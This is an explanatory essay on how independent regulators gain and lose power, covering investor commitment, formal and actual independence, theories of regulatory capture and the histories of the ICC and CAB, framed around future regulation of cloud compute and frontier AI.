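# How independent regulators lose their powers, and what this means for regulating cloud compute and frontier AI models

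## What is an independent regulator, and why do governments create one?

An independent regulator is a public body with legal power over an industry, and the law prevents ministers or the president from making its individual decisions. It may set the price of electricity, license a bank or block a merger. Examples include Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, and Agcom, the Italian communications authority. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes how such bodies, once found mainly in the United States and in a few sectors such as finance, spread from the 1990s to many areas of policy across the world. Many have since lost some of the powers, money or freedom to decide that their founding laws gave them. Sometimes the industry caused this, sometimes politicians did, and sometimes there were good reasons for it. An independent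 regulator for artificial intelligence (AI) would risk the same losses.

### Which industries get a regulator

The classic case for regulating an industry's prices is natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Suppose a water network costs 100 to lay and 1 for each unit of water it delivers, and a town wants 100 units. One firm spends 100 on pipes and 100 on delivery, an average of 2 per unit. If two firms each lay a network and split the town, the average rises to 3, because the second network costs another 100 and delivers no extra water. The competition is also unlikely to last. Once both networks are built, either firm gains from any extra customer who pays more than 1 per unit, so a price war can push the price too low for the two firms to recover the cost of their pipes, until one of them fails. The survivor can then charge well over 2.

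Water and electricity prices are also political because nearly every voter pays them. *The Institutions of Regulation* (Spiller and Tommasi, 2004) defines utilities as businesses that combine economies of scale, equipment with little value in any other use, and customers who make up nearly the whole electorate. Steel mills also have little value in any other use, but a large market has room for many of them, and few voters follow the price of steel.

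A strategic industry is one that a government considers too important to national security, or to the rest of the economy, to leave to the market alone. The label depends on political judgement rather than on the industry's costs. Governments have often treated steel as strategic, although it is not a natural monopoly. An electricity grid is usually both strategic and a natural monopoly.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They rent much of it from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own large data centres and sell access to them over the internet. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several firms compete in both cloud computing and frontier AI, so neither is a natural monopoly in the strict sense, but governments increasingly treat both as strategic.

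### The commitment problem

Many ministries have regulated prices themselves. The main argument for giving the job to an independent regulator concerns investors. Levy and Spiller (1994) developed this argument in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, drawing on the telephone industries of Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom.

A power plant costs 100 to build and 10 a year to run, and it lasts twenty years. Leaving interest aside, the owner needs an income of 15 a year: 10 to run the plant and 5 to recover the 100. The government promises a price that yields at least 15, and the company builds. The 100 is now sunk, meaning the owner cannot recover it by closing the plant. If the government then cuts the price until the plant earns 11 a year, the owner still does better by running it for a surplus of 1 than by closing it and earning nothing.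 The town keeps its electricity, bills fall by more than a quarter, and the government gains votes, but over twenty years the owner recovers only 20 of its 100. Investors who foresee this do not build, so a town that would have paid 15 a year has no plant.

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when a government prefers it now but will want to abandon it later. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, retells the standard example. A government announces that it will never build defences for houses on a flood plain. People who doubt the announcement build there anyway, and once the houses are built, the government would rather protect them than let them flood.

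Borrowing the 100 does not solve the investor's problem. Spiller and Tommasi point out that a bankrupt plant passes to its creditors, who have the same reason to keep it running at 11. The government can also get the same effect without changing the price, by imposing new taxes, quality standards or compulsory investments. Spiller and Tommasi cite the American-owned water company Azurix, which paid almost $440 million for a concession in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires in 1999. Azurix said the province then broke its written commitments on tariffs and on its own share of the investment. Within about two years, the company decided to hand back the concession and go to international arbitration. Investors who do enter such markets protect themselves at customers' expense by charging high prices at the start, doing little maintenance, and choosing only projects that pay back quickly.

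When a government delegates pricing to an independent regulator, it can no longer set the price itself. The decision goes to an official whose term runs past the next election and who is legally required to let an efficient firm recover its costs. That official wins no votes by cutting the plant's income to 11, and a minister who wants the cut cannot order it. If investors trust this arrangement, they will build the plant.

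Investors have reason to look closely at the regulator, because it can appropriate a utility's investment once that investment is irreversible, as Blackmon and Zeckhauser argue in *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process*. Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, warned that an independent agency with a vague mandate might bankrupt a company even against the government's wishes. He treated the agency as one of several safeguards, along with detailed licences that a government cannot change alone and courts that uphold contracts. Jamaica relied on a licence that left its telephone regulator very little discretion. Spiller acknowledged that such tight rules make it harder for a regulator to adjust to new products and technologies. That is a serious drawback for an industry that changes as fast as AI.

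If the commitment argument is right, regulators should be most independent where investors have the most to lose. Gilardi tested this on 106 cases in seventeen West European countries, scoring each from 0 to 1 for its legal independence. Other things equal, telecommunications and electricity regulators scored about 0.32 higher than those for medicines, food safety and the environment, and financial and competition regulators scored 0.22 higher. The pattern fits the theory, although Gilardi cautioned that his data did not show whether investors were reassured. It also suggests that the commitment argument is weaker for a regulator concerned mainly with safety, since its government is not trying to attract capital. There are exceptions, such as Sweden's medicines regulator, which scored 0.69, and Spain's electricity regulator, which scored 0.44. Gilardi also mentions that ministers may want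 someone else to take the blame when safety regulation fails.

### Other reasons to delegate

Governments also delegate to limit what their successors can do. Gilardi quotes an account of telephone privatisation in Britain in which Conservative ministers wanted regulators that a Labour government could not easily take over. An independent regulator also constrains the party that created it if that party returns to office, so creating one appeals most to a party that expects to lose power and stay out for some time. In Gilardi's data, formal independence rises with the risk that a different party will take over, but falls again in countries where parties alternate so quickly that each can expect to be back soon.

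Governments also create independent regulators by imitation, and a government that copies the design has not necessarily decided to accept its consequences. Gilardi and Maggetti report that a country becomes more likely to set up an independent regulator as the number in other countries and sectors grows, even after controlling for many other factors. In fields such as utilities, an independent regulator became the default, and not having one needed explaining.

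The same objection applies to all these motives. A parliament can take back powers that an earlier one delegated, and a promise that is easy to revoke is not reassuring. Scholars of central banks therefore argue that delegation works only where many "veto players" (coalition partners, second chambers and others who must consent to a change of law) can block a reversal. Gilardi found that governments give regulators the most formal independence where there are few veto players. His explanation is that countries with many veto players already have stable policy and so need delegation less. The regulators with the strongest legal protection therefore tend to be in countries where a new government can most easily repeal it.

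### The parts of independence

Independence is a matter of degree, and a government can grant or withhold each part of it separately. The best-known attempt to measure these parts is the index in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002), which is based on 21 questions about what the statutes provide. The table gives the ends of the index's scale for the main parts.

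| Part | Most independent (1) | Least independent (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of the head | By the agency's own board | By one or two ministers |
| Term of office | Over eight years | No fixed term |
| Removal | Impossible | At the appointer's discretion |
| Source of funding | Fees on the industry | Government budget |
| Power to regulate | The agency alone | Advice only |
| Who, apart from a court, can overturn decisions | Nobody | The government, unconditionally |

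Most regulators fall between these ends. A common arrangement is removal protection, a rule that the head can be dismissed only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. A ban on dismissal for policy reasons scores 0.67 on Gilardi's scale. Gilardi and Maggetti divide the power to regulate into making rules, monitoring firms and imposing sanctions. A regulator that can make rules but not impose sanctions has to ask another body to punish a firm that breaks them. If a minister can reverse a regulator's decisions on appeal, its decision in a contested case is only a proposal.

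Gilardi sorts the questions into five groups: the head, the board, relations with government and parliament, finances and organisation, and regulatory powers. He averages the answers within each group, then averages the five results to get the score. In his first set of scores, Oftel, then the British telephone regulator, scored 0.74, its German counterpart 0.48 and the British Food Standards Agency 0.41. Germany had no separate electricity regulator and scored 0. In the larger sample of 2005, the highest score was 0.83.

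The index gives its five parts equal weight, although the part on the agency's head has six questions and the part on regulatory powers has only one. The rule on dismissing the head therefore carries one thirtieth of the total, and the question on powers carries one fifth. A law that allowed a minister to dismiss the head at will, where dismissal had been impossible, would lower the score by about 0.03. Reducing a regulator with sole authority to an adviser would lower it by 0.2. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* criticises the inclusion of powers at all, on the ground that the breadth of an agency's powers is separate from its formal independence. Gilardi conceded that any way of combining the parts is arbitrary. The index is useful for comparing countries and sectors, but poor at detecting when a particular regulator loses its independence, because the change responsible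 may barely alter the score.

### Independence on paper and in practice

A regulator's formal independence, which the law provides, can differ from the independence it has in its daily work, called actual independence, because no statute can foresee every dealing between an agency and the people who want something from it. For example, an agency head with a secure five-year term may still hope to be reappointed, and a minister who is not allowed to give the agency orders can still try to influence it with a phone call.

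Actual independence is harder to observe. Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used the appointment of chief executives as a proxy for it. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, used a broader set of indicators. Those for independence from politicians, which he and Gilardi later summarised, include how often staff move between the agency and politics, how often the two sides are in contact, how partisan the nominations are, and how much influence politicians have over the agency's budget and internal organisation.

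Maggetti concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Across sixteen European regulators, differences in formal independence accounted for only about 5% of the differences in actual independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications agency had much less freedom than their strong statutes implied. With only sixteen cases, the margin of error is wide enough to hide a fairly strong link, so the law may still matter, but reading the statute is not enough to tell whether a regulator is independent.

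### Pressure from two sides

Regulated firms can also threaten a regulator's independence. They have money, expertise and a direct interest in every decision. When they steer a regulator away from the public interest, this is called regulatory capture. Gilardi's index measures only independence from politicians, so it gives full marks for funding from industry fees. But those fees may give the industry influence over the regulator that a treasury grant would not.

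Studies of European regulators have found pressure from both politicians and business. Thatcher, in *Regulation after delegation*, judged that regulators were considerably insulated from elected politicians, while the evidence on their relations with business was more mixed. But in a later study, *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, Rangoni and Thatcher (2022) report that governments politicised regulators to which they had delegated powers over markets such as energy and communications.

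Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that political pressure and industry pressure on a regulator limit each other. "An agency cannot be a servant of two masters", they write, so one that obeys politicians should be fairly independent of the industry. This holds when politicians and the industry want different things. But a government that hopes for investment or a national champion may want what the industry wants, and the regulator can then serve both with the same decision.

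The commitment problem makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a decision that benefits a company reflects the government's purpose or the company's influence. A regulator that refuses to cut the power plant's income from 15 to 11 is doing the job the government created it to do, but it is also protecting the company's revenue against the wishes of voters. *Lobbies, Delegation and the Under-investment Problem in Regulation* (Evans, Levine and Trillas, 2006) even models a government that deliberately chooses a regulator for its pro-industry or anti-industry leanings.

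## What counts as regulatory capture, and how can it be proved?

A regulator that keeps a power plant's income at the promised 15 a year helps the company, but this is regulatory capture only if the industry's actions steered the regulator away from the public interest. The economists who first built a formal theory of capture looked mainly at who gained from a regulation and inferred its purpose from those gains.

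### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the regulation mainly serves that industry. The state can tax people and forbid them to trade, which no firm can do. Stigler listed four favours that an industry may seek from this power:

- A direct subsidy. American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments by 1968, whether or not they carried mail.
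- Control over the entry of rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), then the American airline regulator, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.
- Action on related products. Butter producers want the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread, and airlines support subsidies for airports.
- Price-fixing. A ban on paying interest on current accounts spared American banks from competing for most depositors.

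Stigler thought that an industry would usually rather control entry than receive cash, because newcomers take a share of any subsidy. American limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have found half that sum in cash just as attractive, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner.

To see why an industry can get such a policy in a democracy, suppose a rule keeps out competitors and raises prices. Five firms gain $200 million each ($1 billion in all), and 100 million households lose $12 each ($1.2 billion in all). The country is $200 million worse off, and voters would reject the rule if they voted on it alone. But they vote for a representative every few years, based on many issues. A household that spent an evening studying the rule would use more than $12 worth of time, with almost no chance of changing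 the result. If a firm can raise the chance of getting the rule by 5 percentage points for $5 million, its expected gain is $10 million, twice what it spends.

Organising is also harder for the households. A $50 million campaign against the rule would need only 50 cents from each, but no single contribution decides whether the campaign succeeds, and a household that gives nothing benefits equally if it does. Each household is therefore tempted to free ride by letting others pay. The five firms face the same temptation, but each can see whether the other four have paid, and each has enough at stake to act alone. Coglianese points out in a commentary on Stigler that voters who do not follow policy also cannot punish the politicians whose policies hurt them.

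Stigler tested the theory on truck-weight limits, which every American state had imposed by the early 1930s. Railways were losing freight to trucks, mainly on short journeys, so if they influenced the limits, states with short rail hauls should have had the strictest ones. Stigler also expected farmers to press for heavier trucks, and the public to accept them where the roads could bear the weight. He compared each state's limits with its average rail haul, its number of trucks per 1,000 farm residents and the share of its highways with a high-grade surface. All three were statistically significant in the expected direction. The railways' involvement was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but one that served two or more, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000.

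The finding on road surfaces is also what we would expect if states were protecting the public. The correlation with rail hauls does not show that railways lobbied for the limits in the other states. Stigler's second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers, gave weaker results, and over half of its coefficients were not significant. A critique on ProMarket, an online publication about competition and regulation, calls his findings "far from compelling" because he ran only basic regressions without robustness checks.

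### Why the industry gets only part of what it wants

In Stigler's account, the best-organised group wins. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, worked out how far a politician who wants votes would go to please that group. Let p be the price and π the industry's profit. The politician's support is M(p, π), which falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and rises with profit, because firms return the favour in votes and money. The politician raises the price until the support gained through extra profit equals the support lost among consumers:

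M_π × (dπ/dp) = −M_p

Here M_π is the support the politician gains from one more dollar of profit, dπ/dp is the profit the firms gain when the price rises by a dollar, and −M_p is the support the politician loses from the same price rise. At the monopoly price, dπ/dp is zero, because the firms are already earning as much as they can. Raising the price the last small step to that level would therefore anger consumers and gain the politician almost no support in return, so the politician sets a lower price.

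Suppose each unit costs 2 to make and customers buy 10 − p units at price p. Profit, π, is (p − 2)(10 − p), which is zero at the competitive price of 2 and peaks at 16 at the monopoly price of 6. If the politician's support is π − p²/2, it is −2 at both of those prices and highest at a price of 4, where it is also 4, so the politician chooses that price. The result depends on how strongly each side reacts. If consumers punished high prices four times as severely, the politician would choose the competitive price.

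The example also shows which industries a politician gains most from regulating. Moving the price to 4 from 2 or 6 raises support by 6, but moving it from 5, where a few large firms might already have set it, raises support by only 1.5. Peltzman suggested this may be why governments regulated both natural monopolies, such as railways, and highly competitive trades, such as taxis, before many industries in between.

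Peltzman's result makes it harder to diagnose capture from prices. At a price of 4, the firms earn a profit of 12 that they would not earn under competition, but a politician seeking votes chose that price, so the regulator that enforces it may be under political control. A price below the monopoly level does not rule out industry influence either, because the industry's lobbying may have kept the price above 2.

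### What the agency knows and the legislature does not

Stigler and Peltzman mostly treated the regulator and the politicians as a single decision-maker. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; published as a journal article in 1991) separated them. Its model has a firm, an agency that investigates the firm, and a legislature that depends on the agency's reports.

Suppose a utility's true cost is either $80 million or $100 million a year, depending on its technology. The firm knows which, but the legislature does not. The legislature cannot do without the service, so it has to offer enough to cover $100 million. A firm whose cost is $80 million can claim the higher figure and keep the $20 million difference, which economists call an information rent.

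The agency investigates the firm's cost and sometimes finds proof of it. The agency cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and report that it found none. If it has proof that the cost is $80 million, an honest report would cost the firm $20 million, so the firm would spend up to that amount to prevent it. If the proof shows a cost of $100 million, the firm has no rent to protect.

Influencing an official costs a firm more than the official gains, because a bribe exposes both to prosecution and the official may value hospitality at less than the firm spends on it. Suppose a firm would keep a rent of $20 million if the agency hid proof of its low costs, and must spend $2 to give the agency $1 of benefit. The firm can offer the agency at most $10 million of benefit, so the legislature can match it with a $10 million bonus for that proof. In general, if the rent is R and the firm spends 1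 + λ dollars for each dollar of benefit, the bonus must be at least R/(1 + λ). A law that makes influence more expensive raises λ and so reduces the bonus needed.

The legislature can also reduce the rent itself. In the full model, managers can lower the firm's cost by working harder, and a firm on a fixed payment keeps whatever it saves. If the legislature instead reimburses most of the firm's actual cost, a low-cost firm gains less by posing as a high-cost one, so it has less reason to buy the agency's silence. But its managers also have less reason to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole show that the threat of collusion leads the legislature to weaken a high-cost firm's incentive to cut costs when the agency has found nothing, and that this raises the price. Customers therefore pay more even if no official ever takes a bribe.

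In this model, a group has power over the agency only if it gains from the legislature's ignorance. The firm gains, and people who live near a polluting plant may gain too, because a legislature that knows less about the firm's costs orders less output. Both groups then want the agency to withhold what it knows about those costs, while consumers who want more output have no reason to pay it to do so. Groups with opposing interests can therefore reinforce each other's pressure on the agency.

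Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature serves the public, which they acknowledge is an oversimplification. If legislators also depend on the industry for money or votes, they have little reason to pay the agency for an honest report.

### Reward, threat, information and shared outlook

In this model, the official stays silent in return for a reward. Agrell and Gautier (2012), in *Rethinking Regulatory Capture*, note that conventional models of capture assume that this reward is either money or the promise of a job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain that a firm might prefer to offer a job because hiring a former regulator is public, unlike a bribe, which must stay secret, and so shows current officials that the firm rewards leniency.

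A firm can also use threats, which may work on an official who would never take a bribe. Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella modelled this in *Capture by Threat* (2003). The firm might threaten a lawsuit or a campaign to end the official's career. A successful threat may leave little evidence, because the firm never has to carry it out.

Firms can also influence a regulator through information, since it depends on them for much of what it knows. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls it "information capture" when firms send an agency so many studies and technical comments that its staff and outside groups cannot keep up. The public loses because no one outside the firms can check so much evidence, whereas in Laffont and Tirole's model the harm comes from the agency hiding evidence.

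Officials who work with an industry for years may also come to share its outlook, perhaps without noticing. James Kwak, another legal scholar, calls this "cultural capture". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept the idea but count it as capture only when firms set out to shape opinion for their own benefit and the public was harmed as a result. Under that test, an official who agrees with bankers because they all studied the same economics has not been captured.

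### Capture that blocks entry and capture that weakens rules

Stigler expected an industry to want more regulation, because rules can keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss observe that most recent complaints of capture concern rules that are too weak or not enforced. They call this corrosive capture. One of their examples is American mortgage lending, where two federal bank regulators ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. A bank can also choose the legal form that puts it under the most lenient regulator available.

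The two kinds of capture need different remedies. If airlines use a licensing rule to exclude competitors, abolishing the rule removes their advantage. But if a chemical company has persuaded an agency to stop inspecting its plants, abolishing the agency gives the company what it wanted. A regulator can show both kinds at once, for instance if it charges a licence fee that small firms cannot afford and then rarely inspects the large firms that pay it.

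The severity of capture also matters. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public still gains overall. For example, if a safety regulator would produce a net benefit of $100 million a year without industry influence and produces $60 million with it, abolishing the regulator would cost the public $60 million a year. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) likewise accepts that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it treats.

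### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, clearly enough for others to challenge it.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the change and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

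Many well-known claims of capture do not meet this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

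They make a similar objection to the economist Kip Viscusi's argument about cotton dust in American textile mills. Once the large firms had met the government's dust standard, they stopped asking for changes to it. Viscusi presumed that the firms now valued it because the cost of meeting it kept newcomers out. But the standard could also have lasted through inertia, through public support, or because American law is hard to change. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some.

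Carpenter and Moss consider the CAB the closest American case to full proof of capture, but even it does not meet their standard, because the evidence of the airlines' intent and action is incomplete. In a review of their book, Wallach calls their definition of capture "exceptionally demanding", mainly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are far more common.

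This standard suits a verdict on a past decision. It is most likely to miss the least visible forms of influence, such as a threat that nobody recorded or a report that an agency never wrote. A legislature that wants to ban gifts to officials does not need this level of proof, because it only has to believe that the risk is real and that the ban would impose little burden.

### Three test cases

Suppose the five largest dairies in a country ask the government to make every dairy test its milk for a dangerous bacterium. The test saves hundreds of lives a year and costs very little per litre, though it costs small dairies more per litre than large ones. By Carpenter and Moss's standard this is not capture, because the rule serves the public, even though the large dairies acted deliberately and profit from it. Someone who infers a rule's purpose from who gains might wrongly call it capture.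 If the large dairies had also obtained a clause requiring a laboratory on every site, when a shared laboratory would work just as well, that clause would be capture, because it would shut out small competitors without making milk safer.

Capture is harder to judge when voters wanted the lax rule. Suppose a party promises to relax the smoke limits on wood stoves, wins two elections on that promise and then keeps it. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether the public interest means what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or what economists find when they add up costs and benefits. The relaxed limits meet the first definition but may fail the second, because the smoke may do more harm than the cheaper heating is worth. Even then, there was no capture if the stove makers merely welcomed the change. The case for capture is much stronger if they paid for advertisements that misled voters about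 the smoke and plausibly swung the elections. Carpenter and Moss expect deregulation that voters have approved to qualify as capture less often than deregulation that an agency starts on its own.

Suppose a parliament cuts every public body's budget to reduce a deficit, without industry lobbying, and the utility regulator responds by halving its investigations. Laffont and Tirole suggest that an agency's budget determines its chance of finding proof. If that chance falls from 50% to 25%, the low-cost utility's expected rent rises from $10 million to $15 million, although the utility has done nothing. This is erosion, a loss of the regulator's resources, not capture. It would be political control only if politicians had used the cut to direct the regulator's decisions. The utility now has a reason to oppose restoring the budget. If it lobbies successfully to keep the cut, capture may explain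 why the regulator stays weak, even though the deficit caused the original cut.

### Novak's historical objection

In the opening chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal historian William Novak argues that Americans worried about private interests corrupting their government long before economists studied the subject, and that reformers saw regulation partly as a remedy. He disputes the story capture theorists often tell, in which early reformers naively trusted commissions to serve the public until mid-twentieth-century scholars discovered that industries controlled them. If Novak is right, it is unfair to judge a commission only against an ideal regulator, because one that sometimes favours the railways may still be better than a legislature the railways had already corrupted.

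The best reply is that reformers may have understood the danger and still created a commission that the industry later took over. The advantage that five firms have over 100 million households does not depend on what anyone believed when Congress created the ICC in 1887. Stigler wrote that criticising the ICC for its pro-railway policies was like criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, the commission would behave differently only if its political support changed.

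This reply holds for only part of Stigler's theory. He also claimed that industries usually acquire their regulation in the first place and that it is designed for their benefit. Novak's account of the reformers is evidence against that historical claim, but not against the narrower claim that an industry has strong reasons to influence any regulator it faces.

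## Do regulators weaken as they age?

Stigler believed that industries usually obtain their own regulation, so he would expect a commission to favour the industry from the start. In the 1950s two political scientists had argued that a commission begins by restraining an industry and comes to serve it over time. If they were right, a regulator would weaken regardless of what its founders wrote into the statute or who won the next elections.

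### The life-cycle claim

In *The Marasmus of the ICC* (marasmus is a gradual wasting of the body), Huntington (1952) argued that an agency keeps its powers, budget and independence only while its political supporters outweigh its opponents. It therefore has to find new allies as its old ones lose influence. In Huntington's account, the ICC did this once, turning from farmers and merchants to the railways after the First World War, but then stayed with the railways as they lost traffic to trucks and aircraft.

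Huntington pointed to several symptoms. Between fiscal years 1947 and 1950, the commission's budget rose only from $10.5 million to $11.4 million, and its staff fell by 5%. The Supreme Court sided with it in about 93% of cases in 1936–40, but in only 74% in 1946–50. A new office in the Department of Commerce was taking over leadership of transport policy. The railways praised the commission highly, and a lawyer for one regulated interest had written a book arguing that it did its job well.

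Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, turned this kind of decline into a general life cycle with four stages:

1. Gestation. Years of public anger at an industry produce a law, usually a compromise with vague aims.
2. Youth. The new commission is eager to restrain the industry, but its staff lack experience and the firms fight it in court.
3. Maturity. Voters and politicians lose interest. The commission deals mainly with the firms it regulates and starts to worry about their financial health.
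4. Old age. The commission follows its own precedents and protects established firms, and the legislature sees little reason to give it more money. This lasts until a scandal or an emergency forces a new start.

Huntington's version depends less on age than Bernstein's, because an old agency that found new allies could recover. Bernstein's theory gives a sharper prediction, that a regulator should be most vigorous when young and decline from there, whichever party governs. Evidence against it would include a regulator that favoured the industry from the start, one that regained its vigour in middle age, or a decline that followed elections more closely than age. The theory is harder to refute because it allows a scandal or an emergency to revive a regulator, and almost any recovery follows some crisis.

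A regulator can weaken by losing legal powers, or by keeping them but no longer using them against the industry. The ICC weakened in both ways.

### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the ICC in 1887 under pressure from farmers and merchants who paid high and discriminatory railway charges. The Supreme Court had struck down the states' attempts to regulate those charges a year earlier. The table shows how the ICC's powers changed from 1887 on.

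| Year | Age | Event | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1897 | 10 | The Supreme Court denies it the power to set rates | Fall |
| 1906 | 19 | Congress lets it set maximum rates | Rise |
| 1920 | 33 | Congress adds minimum rates and tells it to secure the railways a fair return | Rise |
| 1935 | 48 | Congress extends its authority to trucking | Rise |
| 1980 | 93 | Congress frees many railway rates and opens trucking to new firms | Fall |
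| 1995 | 108 | Congress abolishes it | End |

The commission first lost power while it was still young and should have been vigorous. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that the 1887 Act let the commission declare a past rate unreasonable but not set future rates. A railway that lost a case could therefore replace an illegal rate of $10 with one of $9.90, and the shipper had to complain again. In a second ruling that year, the Court held that competition could justify charging more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line, one of the practices farmers most resented. The commission lost these powers because the railways found judges who read its statute narrowly, not because it had aged or changed its allies.

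Richard Olney wrote his letter five years before those rulings. He predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views and become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people", protecting the companies from harsher laws. Huntington cites him as a far-sighted adviser whose policy the railways adopted about a quarter of a century later. Until then, the railways resisted the commission, and Congress made it stronger.

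Farmers and shippers, with President Theodore Roosevelt's support, won the Hepburn Act of 1906, which enlarged the commission, let it set maximum future rates and barred railways from owning the products they carried. Huntington places the peak of the commission's power and prestige in the ten years after the Act, when it was between nineteen and twenty-nine years old and still relied on public support. Weingast's (1978) "political cycles" model allows for such a recovery. In that model, producers dominate an agency once voters stop choosing candidates based on the issue it regulates, and lose that control when voters start doing so again.

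The life cycle fits the next thirty years better. The commission had ended the worst abuses, so shippers lost interest, while farmers lost influence as people moved to the cities. The 1920 Act told the commission to set rates that would give the railway industry as a whole a fair return on its assets. Minimum rates stopped one railway from undercutting another. By 1935 the railways were the commission's main supporters, and Huntington says their backing helped the commission extend its authority over other carriers. Trucking firms now needed its permission to enter the business, which protected the railways and existing trucking firms.

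A count of legal powers would therefore show the commission growing stronger between 1920 and 1935, just as it was becoming less useful to the shippers who had demanded it. This could fairly be called maturity in Bernstein's sense, but his theory does not explain why the decline began only after 1906, or why it ended the way it did. In 1980 Congress removed many of the controls that established carriers valued. Trucking companies and their main union fought the change, so it is hard to describe as the last stage of the industry's takeover.

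In *The ICC Re-Examined*, Huntington defended his proposal to end the ICC's independence and move its regulatory work to the Department of Commerce, under the secretary's general policy guidance. Congress instead kept the commission for another four decades, until it had little left to regulate. In 1995, Congress closed the ICC and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board within the Department of Transportation.

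### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The CAB protected the existing airlines from the start, with no early crusading period. A 1934 law had aimed mainly to cap rates and prevent excess profits. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes how the airline industry then secured a more protective system in the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938. The new board could set minimum as well as maximum fares, and it had a duty to promote aviation. It gave the existing airlines the right to keep their routes and concentrated on making sure they earned enough. This looks more like Stigler's theory than Bernstein's.

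The board kept out new national airlines for forty years. Over that time, passenger traffic grew more than 150-fold, but mergers reduced the original sixteen airlines to eleven. An airline that wanted to enter a route had to show that it would not harm the airline already flying it. On 23 of the 100 busiest routes in 1958, a single airline carried at least 90% of the passengers, and on another 57, two airlines together carried that share.

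Protection raised costs as well as prices. The board usually rejected discounts, so airlines on the same route competed by adding flights, which left each plane emptier. Suppose a flight with 100 seats costs $5,500 to run. With 80 passengers, the airline covers its costs at a fare of about $69, but with 55 it needs $100. When the board adopted a formula for fares in the early 1970s, it assumed that airlines would fill 55% of their seats and allowed them a return of 12%. Airlines could therefore charge high fares without making unusual profits, because much of the money covered the cost of empty seats.

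Flights within a single state showed how airlines might operate without the board's control, because it had no authority over their fares or routes. Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and, from 1971, Southwest Airlines in Texas often charged around half as much as federally regulated airlines did for flights of similar length between states. California's busy routes and good flying weather explained part of the difference, but savings were similar in Texas, where the weather was worse. This comparison is stronger than one between fares before and after a reform, because both groups of airlines were buying the same aircraft and fuel at the same time.

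The board had protected airlines from competition for about forty years when the economist Alfred Kahn became its chairman in 1977. He began to approve discounts and new routes while arguing for a change in the law. Most of the large airlines at first opposed deregulation. In 1978 Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act, which ended control of domestic fares and entry and set a date for closing the board. The board closed at the start of 1985. *What caused airline deregulation* quotes the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, who wrote that by the end of the 1970s "capture was nowhere in sight". The article agrees that capture theory explains the reform poorly, but questions whether economists' ideas alone could have brought it about.

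Later accounts generally agree that competition lowered fares. The Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours free markets, also stresses the wider choice of fares. In *Implementing U.S. Airline Industry Deregulation*, Masci accepts that fares fell but lists the problems that followed: financially weak airlines, crowded airports, and mergers that could eventually threaten the competition the reform was meant to create. The board had given airlines profitable routes as a reward for serving unprofitable ones, such as those to small towns. Once competition reduced profits on the busy routes, Congress had to pay for some of the small-town flights directly.

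The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Fares were already falling in real terms before 1978, as jets replaced slower planes, so simply comparing fares before and after deregulation overstates how much it saved passengers. The Transportation Research Board, an American research body, cautions that nobody can know how the industry would have developed under continued regulation, but finds it hard to imagine that a regulated industry would have matched the later innovations in pricing and service.

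This and the intrastate flights make the CAB the best example of a regulator whose closure served the public. It also fits what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, apart from the gaps they found in the proof. However, a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, was responsible for aircraft safety, and Congress left its safety powers in place. Airlines later reached record levels of safety, which surprised many critics of deregulation. The case for abolishing fare controls therefore does not support abolishing inspections.

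### Coalitional drift

Changes in who governs might explain these reversals if age does not. Politicians who create a regulator face two dangers. Its officials may depart from the purpose the politicians intended, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift, or other politicians may take office and undo that purpose, which is coalitional drift.

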